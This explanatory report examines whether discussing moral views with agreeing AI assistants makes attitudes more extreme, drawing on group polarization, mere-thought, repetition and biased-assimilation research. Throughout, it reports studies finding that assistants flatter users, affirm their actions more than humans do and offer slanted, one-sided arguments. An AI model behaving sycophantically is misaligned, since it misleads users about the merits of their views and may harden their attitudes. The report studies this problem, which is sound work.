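# Whether conversation with an agreeing AI makes moral attitudes more extreme

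## What would it mean for an agreeing AI to make moral attitudes more extreme?

People who discuss an issue with others on their own side often come away holding the shared view more strongly. Psychologists call this group polarization. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to agree with their users, validate them and flatter them, whether or not the users have earned it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If an agreeing assistant affects people as a like-minded group does, a person who talks through a moral view with it will often come away with a more extreme form of that view.

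The question matters in practice because many people now use AI assistants, some of them for moral advice. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used one in the week before a May 2026 survey, and that 43% of users turned to one for major decisions. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes people who think through ethical dilemmas with an assistant. In a survey of 695 US adults, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The assistants also tend to agree with users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

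An assistant can only agree with a view that the user states or reveals, and few users state one. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for that purpose in October. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them, mostly practical requests for an explanation, a draft or a summary. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, 3.3% of conversations were political, and users gave an opinion of their own in 8.2% of those, which is about one in every 370 conversations overall. WildChat's users volunteered their data and may not be typical. But ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, and if each had one conversation a week, the same rate would mean more than two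 million conversations a week in which a user states a political opinion.

### Extremity, certainty and the gap between people

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, such as a food, a politician or assisted dying. Psychologists usually measure it on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favor. The rating shows which side the person is on and how extreme the attitude is, meaning how far it is from the neutral midpoint. DeMarree, Petty and colleagues (2020), in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*, give the example of two people who rate Mexican food at 2 and −2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Their attitudes are equally extreme even though they disagree, because both ratings are two points from the midpoint.

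Attitudes to assisted dying can be measured on a seven-point scale, where 1 is strong opposition, 4 is neutral and 7 is strong support. An answer's extremity is its distance from 4, so it ranges from 0 to 3. If Maria answers 5 before she talks with an assistant and 6 afterwards, her extremity has risen from 1 to 2, and her attitude has become more extreme in the ordinary sense.

Tom answers 5 both times. Before the conversation he would have said he was 60% sure of his position, and afterwards he says 85%. His extremity has not changed, but his attitude certainty, or how sure he is that his position is right, has risen. DeMarree and colleagues stress that one can be high when the other is low. A person can be entirely sure that a thing is "just OK", or hold an extreme view that a little doubt would dislodge. Tom's change still matters, because attitudes that people hold with certainty last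 longer, resist persuasion better and predict behavior better.

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, divide certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is valid. In their experiments, expressing an attitude repeatedly affected its clarity, while hearing that other people agreed affected its correctness. In a conversation with an agreeing assistant, the user has to put the view into words, perhaps several times, and then hears that it is a good one. If the user comes away more certain, part of the increase may come from stating the view rather than from the assistant's agreement.

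Now suppose two people are on opposite sides, with Ruth starting at 3 and Daniel at 5. Each talks with an assistant that agrees with them, and they finish at 2 and 6. Both have become more extreme, and the gap between them has doubled from two points to four. Their average is still 4, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the change. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) therefore measures polarization by the gap between the two sides, calculated as the average final choice of people who first leaned one way minus that of people who first leaned the other. Depolarization is a narrowing of that gap.

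Group polarization is a different quantity, despite the name. It occurs when people who already lean the same way discuss an issue and their average moves further in that direction, as when three people at 5, 5 and 6 finish at 6, 6 and 7. This can happen without an opposing camp. How extreme each person is can also change while the gap between people stays the same. If an assistant persuades both Ruth and Daniel to be one point more favorable to assisted dying, they move to 4 and 6 and are still two points apart, but Ruth is now neutral and Daniel is more extreme than he was.

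The scale also limits the change a study can measure. Someone who starts at 7 cannot move up, however much an assistant encourages them. If four participants out of ten start at 7 and the other six each move up half a point, the average rise is 0.3 points rather than 0.5. People who start at 7 can still move inward, so a careless second answer can turn a 7 into a 6 but not into an 8. A study of strongly committed people, whose further hardening would cause the most concern, can therefore miss a real effect or even show slight moderation that no chatbot caused.

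### Moral attitudes, factual beliefs and one's own conduct

Whether an attitude is moral depends on how the person holds it. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, contrast moral convictions with preferences and conventions. A taste in music is a preference, and people readily tolerate those who do not share it. Driving on the right is a convention, since driving on the left is wrong in the United States but fine in Britain. Moral conviction is the sense that a position is a matter of right and wrong, and people who have it tend to think that the position holds everywhere. To measure it, researchers typically ask people how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, with answers from "not at all" to "very much".

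Moral conviction differs from certainty, since a person can be quite sure of a preference. It comes in degrees and varies from person to person on the same topic. Skitka and colleagues note that some people's attitudes to abortion reflect a personal preference, others' a commitment to a religious community, and others' a conviction about right and wrong. An experiment on abortion or gun control therefore studies moral attitudes in only some of its participants, and the experimenter can identify them only by asking.

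Moral convictions hold up better than other attitudes against pressure from authorities and peers, which is some reason to expect them to behave differently. But this strength helps people resist being talked out of a view. It offers no obvious protection against an agreeing assistant, which pushes in the direction the person already favors.

Unlike moral attitudes, factual beliefs can be checked against a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to find the true rule behind sets of numbers. Among those who worked with a default chatbot, meaning one without added instructions to agree or disagree, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points, a small effect. Because the task had a correct rule, the researchers could check whether people had become more confident in something false. Researchers have no such answer for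 assisted dying. People with a strong moral conviction usually experience it as an objective truth (across 21 issues, moral conviction and perceived objectivity had a correlation of 0.50), but that experience doesn't give researchers a way to check whether the conviction is correct. Maria's move from 5 to 6 is not in itself a mistake, since she may have heard a good argument.

A judgment of one's own conduct is narrower than a moral attitude. Suppose a woman believes that lying to friends is generally wrong, and that she lied to one of them last week. After an assistant takes her side, she may feel surer that this particular lie was justified without changing her attitude to lying in general. She also has a personal stake in that judgment, which she may not have in a debate about assisted dying. Cheng and colleagues studied judgments of this sort and found that a single conversation with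 a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. This is worrying, but it does not show that anyone's moral attitudes became more extreme.

The same caution applies to figures on how people use assistants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined a million conversations for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. That count covers people asking what they themselves should do. It leaves out requests for general opinions, and so most conversations about whether a practice is right or wrong.

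### Ways of agreeing

An assistant can agree by supplying arguments, by endorsing the view or by flattering the person. If a user writes that eating meat is wrong, the assistant might describe the evidence that pigs feel pain without giving a verdict, tell the user they are right, or praise their compassion. Most agreeable answers mix these, but they can occur separately. For example, an assistant can compliment someone on a thoughtful question and then list four objections to their view.

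Each kind of agreement could affect attitudes differently. Supporting arguments give users new information and, if the arguments are sound, some reason to change their attitude. Endorsement adds no reasons, but it resembles learning that other people agree, which Petrocelli and colleagues linked to the sense of being correct. Flattery concerns the person, not the issue, and might raise users' trust in their own judgment or only make the conversation more pleasant.

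Conlon and Schwardmann measured one-sided argument, agreement and flattery in conversations about 30 decisions, including how much money to give away and which public policies to support. Their default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. Overall, it offered 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. It was also more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all 30 tasks. Users therefore heard a slanted case, though it still included many opposing arguments.

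Published rates of sycophancy depend heavily on which kind of agreement the researchers counted. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It used an automatic grader to check whether the model was willing to push back, hold its position when challenged, keep praise proportionate and speak frankly. Cheng and colleagues instead counted how often models affirmed a user's actions, and found that they did so 49% more often than people. The two figures do not contradict each other, because Anthropic's is a share of conversations and Cheng's is a comparison with human answers.

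### Compared with what?

A change in attitude between the start and end of a conversation does not show that the conversation caused it. Zu found that the political positions American users expressed to ChatGPT became more extreme after the Associated Press called the US presidential election for Donald Trump on November 6, 2024, while those in comparable conversations in other countries did not. A researcher who tested an agreeing chatbot on Americans that week without a comparison group might have attributed the effect of the news to the chatbot.

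Experiments deal with this by randomly assigning some participants to a comparison condition, in which they do something else. The choice of comparison condition can determine the result. In an example with invented numbers, five groups each start with an average extremity of 1.5 on the seven-point scale.

| What participants did | Extremity afterwards | Agreeing chatbot's result minus this one |
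|---|---|---|
| Talked with an agreeing chatbot | 1.5 | n/a |
| Had no conversation | 1.5 | 0 |
| Talked with a neutral chatbot | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| Talked with a disagreeing chatbot | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| Did whatever they would otherwise have done | 1.7 | −0.2 |

In this example, the agreeing chatbot did not change people's attitudes. Its apparent effect depends on what it is compared with, and each comparison is valid but answers a different question. The chatbot looks harmless compared with no conversation. It looks strongly polarizing compared with the disagreeing chatbot, but only because the disagreeing chatbot made people more moderate. It even looks moderating compared with people's usual alternative, which here is often a talk with a like-minded friend.

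Comparing people who use an agreeing chatbot with people who have no conversation measures the total effect of using the chatbot, including the effect of spending ten minutes thinking about the issue. A comparison with a neutral chatbot comes closer to isolating the effect of agreement, since both groups have a conversation, but the result depends on what the neutral chatbot discusses. If it discusses gardening, only the people using the agreeing chatbot have to put their moral view into words. A chatbot that sets out both sides of the issue avoids that problem but may also moderate people's views. Default chatbots already lean toward the user, so a comparison with one measures only the effect of additional agreement.

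Existing experiments differ in what they compare an agreeing chatbot with. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group with no chat. They observe that Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one, cannot say how either compares with using no AI. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics. According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), these experiments compared an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one, an unprompted one and a control condition, which makes it possible to see which chatbot changed people's attitudes.

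The most important comparison for judging how assistants affect society is with what people would have done without them, but it is also the hardest to build. Without the chatbot, one user might have called a sister who always takes their side, another might have read an article by an opponent, and a third might have gone to bed without discussing it. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The transcripts do not record whom the others would have asked.

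## Why do like-minded groups become more extreme when they talk?

Psychologists came across group polarization while studying risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. Participants in studies of this kind advise imaginary people who face a gamble. In one item, a writer who lives comfortably off cheap westerns wonders whether to spend years on a serious novel, and participants mark the lowest chance of success at which she should try. They answer alone, then discuss the item in groups of about five until they agree. The groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average, a result psychologists called the risky shift.

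The name "risky shift" turned out to be wrong, because discussing some dilemmas made groups more cautious. For example, most people advise a father of two with a low-paid job and no savings against selling his life insurance to buy a promising stock, and they advise against it more firmly after talking. Groups moved further in the direction their members already leaned. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in attitudes that had nothing to do with risk. French students already liked their president and disliked Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they also found that the effect is likely when a subject involves people personally, as moral subjects often do.

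David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the research in 1976 in *The group polarization phenomenon*, and researchers still use the newer name, "group polarization". Sunstein (2009) reports in *Going to Extremes* that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries had found the effect.

In the standard experiment, each person rates an issue privately, the group discusses it, and each person rates it privately again. The second rating is private because people may go along with a group aloud without changing their minds. The researcher then compares the average rating before and after. Compromise alone would not move that average. For example, three people who started at 5, 5 and 6 would all end near 5.3, which was already their average.

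Coarse scales can make a group's average seem to move when it has not. Suppose three people's real positions are 5.4, 5.4 and 5.9, but the form allows only whole numbers. They mark 5, 5 and 6, which average 5.33. If they then compromise on their true average, 5.57, all three mark 6, and the recorded average rises to 6.

People are also bad at noticing their own polarization. Jessica Keating and colleagues (2013) had small like-minded groups discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. Participants underestimated how much their attitudes had changed, because they misremembered what they had thought before. A person who reports that a conversation didn't change their views may therefore be mistaken.

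### Arguments, comparison and identity

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive arguments theory, which holds that a person's attitude reflects the balance of arguments they know, and that discussion changes this balance because group members know different arguments.

Suppose three friends favor legalizing assisted dying. Each knows two arguments for it that the other two have not heard, and all three know the same argument against it. Once they have shared their arguments, each knows six for and one against. If they give each argument about equal weight, all three now have reason to favor legalization more strongly, even if nobody flattered or pressured anyone.

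The shift depends on the friends knowing different arguments. If all three had started with the same two arguments in favor, they would have learned nothing from the conversation, and the theory predicts no change. The new arguments must also mostly favor one side. People who lean in favor of something tend to know more arguments for it than against it, so most of the arguments each person hears for the first time support the side they are already on.

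Social comparison theory instead explains the shift by how people want to see themselves. Most people like to think they are at least as committed as their peers to whatever their peers admire, but they tend to underestimate how committed those peers are. On the item about the writer, a typical person would tell her to go ahead at a 4 in 10 chance of success, but guesses that others would want 5 or 6 in 10. In discussion, this person learns that others are just as bold, and some bolder. Some people who thought they were ahead of the group find that they are average, and take a more extreme position to get ahead again. Others had held back because they thought their view was unusual, and now feel free to express it fully.

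Experiments support each theory by testing its proposed cause without the other's. People become more extreme after hearing arguments, even if they don't learn where the speakers stand. They also become more extreme after seeing other people's ratings without hearing any arguments, though usually less than after a lively discussion.

According to self-categorization theory, which John Turner and colleagues developed, people who think of themselves as members of a group move toward the position that best represents it. That position is close to the views of fellow members and far from those of the opposing camp, so it is not always the group's average. The theory expresses this as a ratio of a member's average distance from the opponents to their average distance from the other members of their own group.

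Suppose a group's four members are at 4, 5, 6 and 7 on the seven-point scale, which averages 5.5, and their opponents are all at 2. The person at 5 is three points from the opponents and on average 1.33 points from the other members, and dividing the first distance by the second gives a ratio of 2.25. The person at 6 is four points from the opponents and also 1.33 points on average from the other members, so the ratio is 3. The people at 4 and 7 have ratios of 1 and 2.5. The most representative position is therefore 6, and if everyone moves toward it, the group's average rises.

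The theory makes the unusual prediction that the same group should shift in different directions depending on whom it compares itself with. Michael Hogg, Turner and Barbara Davidson tested this in 1990 and found that a group's idea of its own norm moved toward risk when the opposing group was cautious and toward caution when it was risky.

In 1986 Daniel Isenberg combined the results of 21 articles, with 33 separate effects, that tested either persuasive arguments or social comparison. The average correlation with the shift in people's positions was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Both correlations are large for social psychology. Isenberg concluded that the two processes work together and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

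That went against Burnstein and Vinokur, who had made the stronger claim that arguments alone can produce the shift. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* they answered Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who held that comparison motivates people to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. Isenberg's averages support neither side's strongest claim. The averages also come from different experiments on different topics, so the higher average for arguments does not show that arguments matter more in every discussion. Comparison may even matter more for moral topics. Martin Kaplan's 1989 work on juries suggests that arguments dominate when a group has to settle a fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, while comparison matters more in value judgments, such as how long the sentence should be.

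How hard people think may also matter. In *Group Polarization Revisited*, Sieber and Ziegler (2019) report two experiments that varied how much effort participants put into processing information, what they learned about the group's average position, and how persuasive the arguments were. A third experiment, with real group discussions, gave consistent results. Sieber and Ziegler argue that effort helps determine how arguments and comparison with others combine, so two groups that hear the same things can shift for different reasons.

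A harder problem for the older theories is that they predict a shift too often. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) points out that both the argument and the comparison accounts imply a shift whenever a like-minded group discusses a matter of judgment, however its members' opinions are spread. But *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) cites a 1999 experiment by Noah Friedkin in which the effect was largely absent. Friedkin's own theory of social influence suggests that groups vary because people with extreme views may be harder to move. If three people start at 5, 5 and 7, and the one at 7 stays put while the others come halfway, they finish at 6, 6 and 7, and the average rises from 5.67 to 6.33. If all three start at 5, nobody pulls them outward. On this view, the same topic and the same degree of agreement can produce a large shift in one group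 and none in another.

### Racial attitudes and the Colorado experiment

Most of the early dilemmas concerned careers and investments. In 1970, Myers and George Bishop studied a moral subject. They gave high school students a questionnaire on racial attitudes and used the scores to sort them into groups with high, medium and low prejudice. As io9's *How To Get Public Opinion On Your Side* recounts, the groups discussed school busing, desegregation and housing covenants, the clauses in property deeds that barred sales to members of particular groups. When the students retook the questionnaire, the high-prejudice groups had become more prejudiced and the low-prejudice groups less so.

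Discussion strengthened whichever attitude a group started with. That result is partly welcome, because students with little prejudice became even less prejudiced.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, applied the design to adults and current political disputes. They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and screened them to keep the groups like-minded. Five groups in each city discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions alone, tried to reach a consensus with their group on each issue, and then gave their private opinions again.

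Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives more conservative. The largest change was on climate. In Colorado Springs, average support for a treaty fell from about 5.1 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale, from near the middle to clear opposition. In Boulder, where support started near the top of the scale, it rose only from 9.2 to 9.4. The gap between the cities grew from about 4.1 points to 6.5 on climate, from 3.0 to 4.8 on affirmative action, and from 6.7 to 7.5 on civil unions. Opinions within the groups also became more alike.

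Politeness toward the group is unlikely to explain the shift, because these ratings were private. A general drift in one direction, such as from that week's news, can't easily explain why the two cities moved opposite ways. Some of the shift might have come from thinking about the issues for longer, since people's opinions can strengthen after a few minutes of thought alone. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) also found that repeating one's own view during a discussion adds to the shift. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because 63 people from two unusually one-sided places are a small basis for estimating how far such groups move in general.

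### Why deliberative polls find the opposite

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has spent decades organizing discussions that tend to turn out differently. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues for a day or more, and answers the questionnaire again. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes the best-known American example, America in One Room, which brought 523 people to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants read balanced briefing materials vetted by experts from both parties, talked in small groups with moderators, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other.

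In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report large changes that brought Republicans and Democrats closer together. For example, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to enter legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. A control group answered the same questions without taking part. Norman Bradburn, one of the organizers, and coauthors found that participants still differed from the control group about a year later, both in how they meant to vote and in how they voted.

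Citizens who discussed divisive issues moved apart in Colorado and closer together in Dallas. The most obvious difference is who was in each group, and persuasive arguments theory explains why that should matter. Suppose the three friends who favor assisted dying talk with three opponents. Each opponent knows two arguments against it that the other opponents don't, and all three know the same one argument for it. If none of the two camps' arguments overlap, everyone leaves with seven arguments on each side, and both camps have reason to move toward the middle.

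Social comparison theory can predict the reverse, since people might compare themselves with their own side and try to outdo it. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, also by Vinokur and Burnstein, tested the two predictions in two experiments with 455 undergraduates. When a group contained two camps of similar size, the gap between them shrank greatly. The whole group's average still moved further in the direction it already leaned, but this shift was small compared with the narrowing. Discussion in a mixed group can therefore bring people's views closer together without a weekend-long event or a panel of experts.

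The briefing materials could have a similar effect even among people who agree. Suppose the three friends each read a booklet with five new arguments on each side before they talk. They finish with eleven arguments for and six against, instead of six and one. They still know more arguments in favor, but the ratio is slightly lower than the two to one they began with. This assumes that they read both halves of the booklet fairly. *Measuring processing biases in balanced argument experiments* describes how arguments from both sides moderate people's attitudes, while a tendency to favor arguments that fit what they already believe makes those attitudes more extreme. The evidence on which effect is stronger is mixed.

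Moderators can encourage people with doubts to speak and stop the most committed member from dominating. The Colorado groups also had to try for a consensus, which gives people a reason to pressure doubters to agree, whereas participants in deliberative polls only give their individual opinions at the end. The Dallas participants had a whole weekend, including meals and corridor conversations with people from the other party, and some may have read about the issues before they came.

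Comparing Colorado with Dallas cannot separate these influences, because they all changed at once. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä came closer with an experiment in Finland, published in 2015 as *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* They sorted people by their attitude to immigration and assigned some to like-minded groups and others to mixed ones. Both kinds of group had facilitators and received background information. People who opposed immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only with others who opposed it. Agreement within the group was evidently not enough to make them more extreme when the discussion had rules and the members had information that their own side had not chosen.

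Mixed groups and balanced information can each reduce polarization, which is strongest when people have neither. The Colorado groups are the closer model for an ordinary conversation among friends, which has no moderator or briefing booklet.

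## Can one agreeing partner have the same effect as a group?

Someone who discusses a moral view with an AI assistant has only one partner, and it isn't a person. One partner can supply new arguments as easily as five can, but social comparison seems to require peers. Members of a discussion group also think about the issue and put their own views into words. Either of these can make an attitude more extreme, even without a partner.

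### Thinking about a view and stating it

The psychologist Abraham Tesser began studying the effect of thought alone in the 1970s. In a 1973 experiment, he and a colleague introduced participants to a likeable or a dislikeable partner, then let some of them think about the partner and distracted the others. Compared with distracted participants, those who thought about the likeable partner liked them more, and those who thought about the dislikeable partner liked them less, although nobody had learned anything new. Psychologists call this the mere thought effect. The period of thought can be short. Valenti and Tesser (1981), in *On the mechanism of thought-induced attitude change*, compared 90 seconds of thought with 90 seconds of distraction.

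Tesser's explanation is that thinking about something makes people's beliefs about it more consistent with their overall feeling. Suppose Maria mildly favors assisted dying. As she thinks about it, she may dwell on a relative's painful death and think less about her worry that disabled patients could feel pressure to die. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) explores whether time to think also changes how people regard their own thoughts. If Maria becomes more confident in her thoughts, they may affect her attitude more.

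Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, found that mere thought made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analyzing reasons made them slightly less so. A friendly assistant might therefore still moderate a user's view by asking them to examine their reasons for it.

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, tested whether repeatedly stating a view makes it more extreme. Their first experiment asked 150 students about 15 issues, including abortion rights and capital punishment. Half answered on nine-point scales, and half chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Each student answered about some issues up to five times and others not at all, then gave a final rating on a 29-point scale. Students who chose between two words gave more extreme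 final ratings on issues they had answered about more often. Repetition made no difference for those who used the nine-point scales, perhaps because they remembered their earlier numbers and stuck to them.

Choosing between two words forces neutral people to take a side, which could have produced the result. In the second experiment, 61 students instead described their feelings aloud in their own words and could say they had no strong feelings. The final scale measured distance from neutral, from 0 to 14 points. Extremity averaged 7.98 on issues the students had not spoken about, 7.78 on those they had spoken about once, and 9.08 on those they had spoken about five times. The difference between never and five times equals about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

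A third experiment suggests that this has little to do with moral or political feeling. Fifty-five students described the colors of Chinese characters in various shades between red and blue. The more often they had described a character, the closer to pure red or pure blue they later remembered it. Repetition may lead people to drop the qualifications from a judgment. In the second experiment, students' spoken answers also tended to become more extreme and less elaborate with repetition, though the evidence for those trends was weaker. Downing and colleagues warn against relying too much on the comparison with colors, and they do not claim that the effect on attitudes lasts.

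Another possibility is that the students' attitudes did not change. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, considers whether people who have repeated a judgment use the ends of an ambiguous scale to express confidence. If so, the students' ratings became more extreme because the students became more certain.

An AI assistant can easily lead a user to state the same view repeatedly. The students in the second experiment were responding to a computer screen, so the polarizing effect of repetition does not depend on a human listener. It does not depend on agreement either, and an assistant that asks neutral questions could lead a user to restate a view just as often as one that praises every answer. Stating an opinion once, as a user might when asking for help with an essay, had no polarizing effect in the experiment.

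### A partner who repeats the user's arguments

In most discussions, people who talk a lot about an issue also hear a lot about it, so the effects of speaking and listening are hard to separate. Brauer and colleagues separated them in a study of 140 students, placed in groups of four who broadly agreed on five issues. Each student took part in 15 paired meetings, in which one student spoke for 30 seconds while the other listened silently, and then they swapped. A schedule controlled how often each student stated a view on each issue, how often they heard one, and from how many people.

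Each additional time a student stated a view, it became about 0.09 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 14. Hearing one more statement had no reliable effect. Hearing from one more person raised extremity by about 0.21 points, though this fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Agreement from three people therefore seemed to have more effect than the same number of statements from one person. Because an assistant is a single voice however often it agrees, this counts against it having the full effect of a group.

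But people don't always keep track of how many others they have heard an opinion from. Weaver (2007) found that a familiar opinion seems more common in a group, even when it is familiar because one person repeated it. The opinion seems common because it comes to mind easily, without conscious reasoning. Repeated agreement from an assistant might have the same effect, although Weaver studied opinions within human groups.

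Brauer and colleagues transcribed what students said in 16 of the groups. They found that stating a view had a larger effect in groups where members took up one another's arguments, which they had not predicted. The correlation was 0.62 and remained large when they accounted for the quality of the arguments.

The researchers tested this in a second experiment with groups of three, who talked for 16 minutes. In half the groups, they privately told one member to reuse the others' arguments, with phrases such as "As Jennifer pointed out earlier". In the other half, they told everyone to avoid doing so. Each additional statement of a view raised extremity by 0.44 points in groups told to reuse arguments and by 0.14 points in groups told not to, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded one group, whose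 members had almost nothing to say about any of the issues.

Brauer's result may be the closest match in the older experiments to a conversation with an AI, because assistants often restate a user's point before building on it. If Maria writes that nobody should have to die in agony, an assistant may repeat her argument in better prose and add an example. Brauer's result suggests that this could strengthen her view more than stating it to a silent listener would.

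Whether the result applies to AI assistants depends on why it happens. Brauer and colleagues offer three explanations. First, people may remember an argument better after hearing someone else use it, and an assistant could have that effect. Second, they may feel responsible for convincing the other person, which makes less sense when the partner is software. The third explanation, which the researchers favor, is validation, in which people conclude that their argument must be good because someone else uses it. An assistant can provide validation only to users who respect its judgment. All of this is inference from conversations between students.

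### Whose agreement counts?

Agreement can make people more extreme even when it comes without arguments. Robert Baron and colleagues studied this in four experiments, reported in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996). College women rated how attractive other people were, and their ratings became more extreme when others agreed and less extreme when others disagreed. Dental patients rated the comfort of a dental chair more extremely after someone agreed with their opinion. In a third experiment, people gave more to charity and were more confident in their opinions when others had agreed with them.

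The last experiment repeated the attractiveness ratings but varied how long participants looked before judging. Agreement and disagreement affected confidence more after a brief look, as one would expect if people rely on others when they have little information. The effect on extremity was the same after long and brief looks. A statistical analysis supported the idea that agreement makes people more confident, which then makes their ratings more extreme.

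In the dental chair experiment, the effect appeared whether the agreement came from fellow patients or from the dentist, so corroboration evidently does not have to come from a peer. Perhaps an AI assistant can have a similar effect on users who regard it as knowledgeable. But a dentist has experience with many patients in the chair, and it is less clear what would make an assistant an authority on whether assisted dying is wrong. Users who know that the assistant agrees with nearly everyone have a further reason to discount its agreement.

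Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* reports a discussion experiment on a charged political opinion that was part of participants' identity. Information helped change opinions, but hearing it from other people mattered most. If an assistant's messages don't feel social, they may have only the weaker effect of information read on a page.

Social comparison applies less well to a chatbot. A person who wants to be at least as committed as their friends has no obvious need to outdo a chatbot. But an assistant can still report what other people think. If it told Maria that most people her age support assisted dying more strongly than she does, that could affect her as a group discussion might. She would be comparing herself with the people the assistant describes, so this works only if she believes the description and cares about those people.

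Self-categorization theory attributes group polarization to group identity, which an assistant could also evoke in a user who is alone. An assistant has no side of its own in the ordinary sense, but it can describe a dispute as a contest between the user's allies and their opponents. That could lead the user to think and respond as a member of a group. Simply agreeing with the user might not have this effect.

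### When the evidence supports both sides

An assistant can give someone arguments more easily than it can take the place of a group of peers. Even agreeable assistants give some opposing arguments, which should moderate the views of people who weigh both sides fairly. But in an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979, reading evidence on both sides seemed to make people's views more extreme.

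One experiment included 48 Stanford students with firm views on capital punishment, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not, along with criticisms of each and replies. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports that, on a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the study that found none at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Afterward, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

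The first result, judging evidence by whether it fits one's existing view, is called biased assimilation, and later research supports it. In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto (2018) combined many experiments and found an average correlation of 0.245 between people's politics and their judgments of information. The bias was nearly the same among liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

The second result, that mixed evidence makes people's views diverge further, is much less secure. The students reported how much they thought their attitudes had changed, which people are bad at judging. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found polarization on capital punishment when they used self-reported change, but none when they compared attitudes measured before and after. On affirmative action, they found no polarization even in the self-reports.

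*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, concluded that genuine polarization after reading mixed evidence happens, but infrequently. Kuhn and Lao distinguish a moderate person who becomes extreme from a neutral person who arrives at a moderate position, which they call "articulating a position". Both count as a rise in extremity, but the second may only mean that someone has made up their mind. They also present data suggesting that engaging with the topic produces these changes even without new evidence, which again points to mere thought as the explanation.

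Guess and Coppock object on different grounds, that the 1979 experiment had no control condition. Everyone read the same mixture of evidence, so the researchers could not measure the effect of either half. When Guess and Coppock gave that mixture to 118 people online, they got the same result, with each side reporting that its views had become more extreme. But those people were part of a 686-person experiment that randomly varied how many favorable and unfavorable reports each person read. Comparing the groups showed that people moved, if at all, in the direction of the evidence, even when it contradicted their views.

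Guess and Coppock found the same in an experiment on the minimum wage with 1,169 people, and in one on gun control with 2,122, which they ran days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. They acknowledge that averages cannot rule out backlash in some individuals. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, do report polarization, especially among people with the strongest prior views. In their experiments on affirmative action and gun control, people also argued against opposing points, accepted supporting ones uncritically, and sought out sources on their own side when they could choose.

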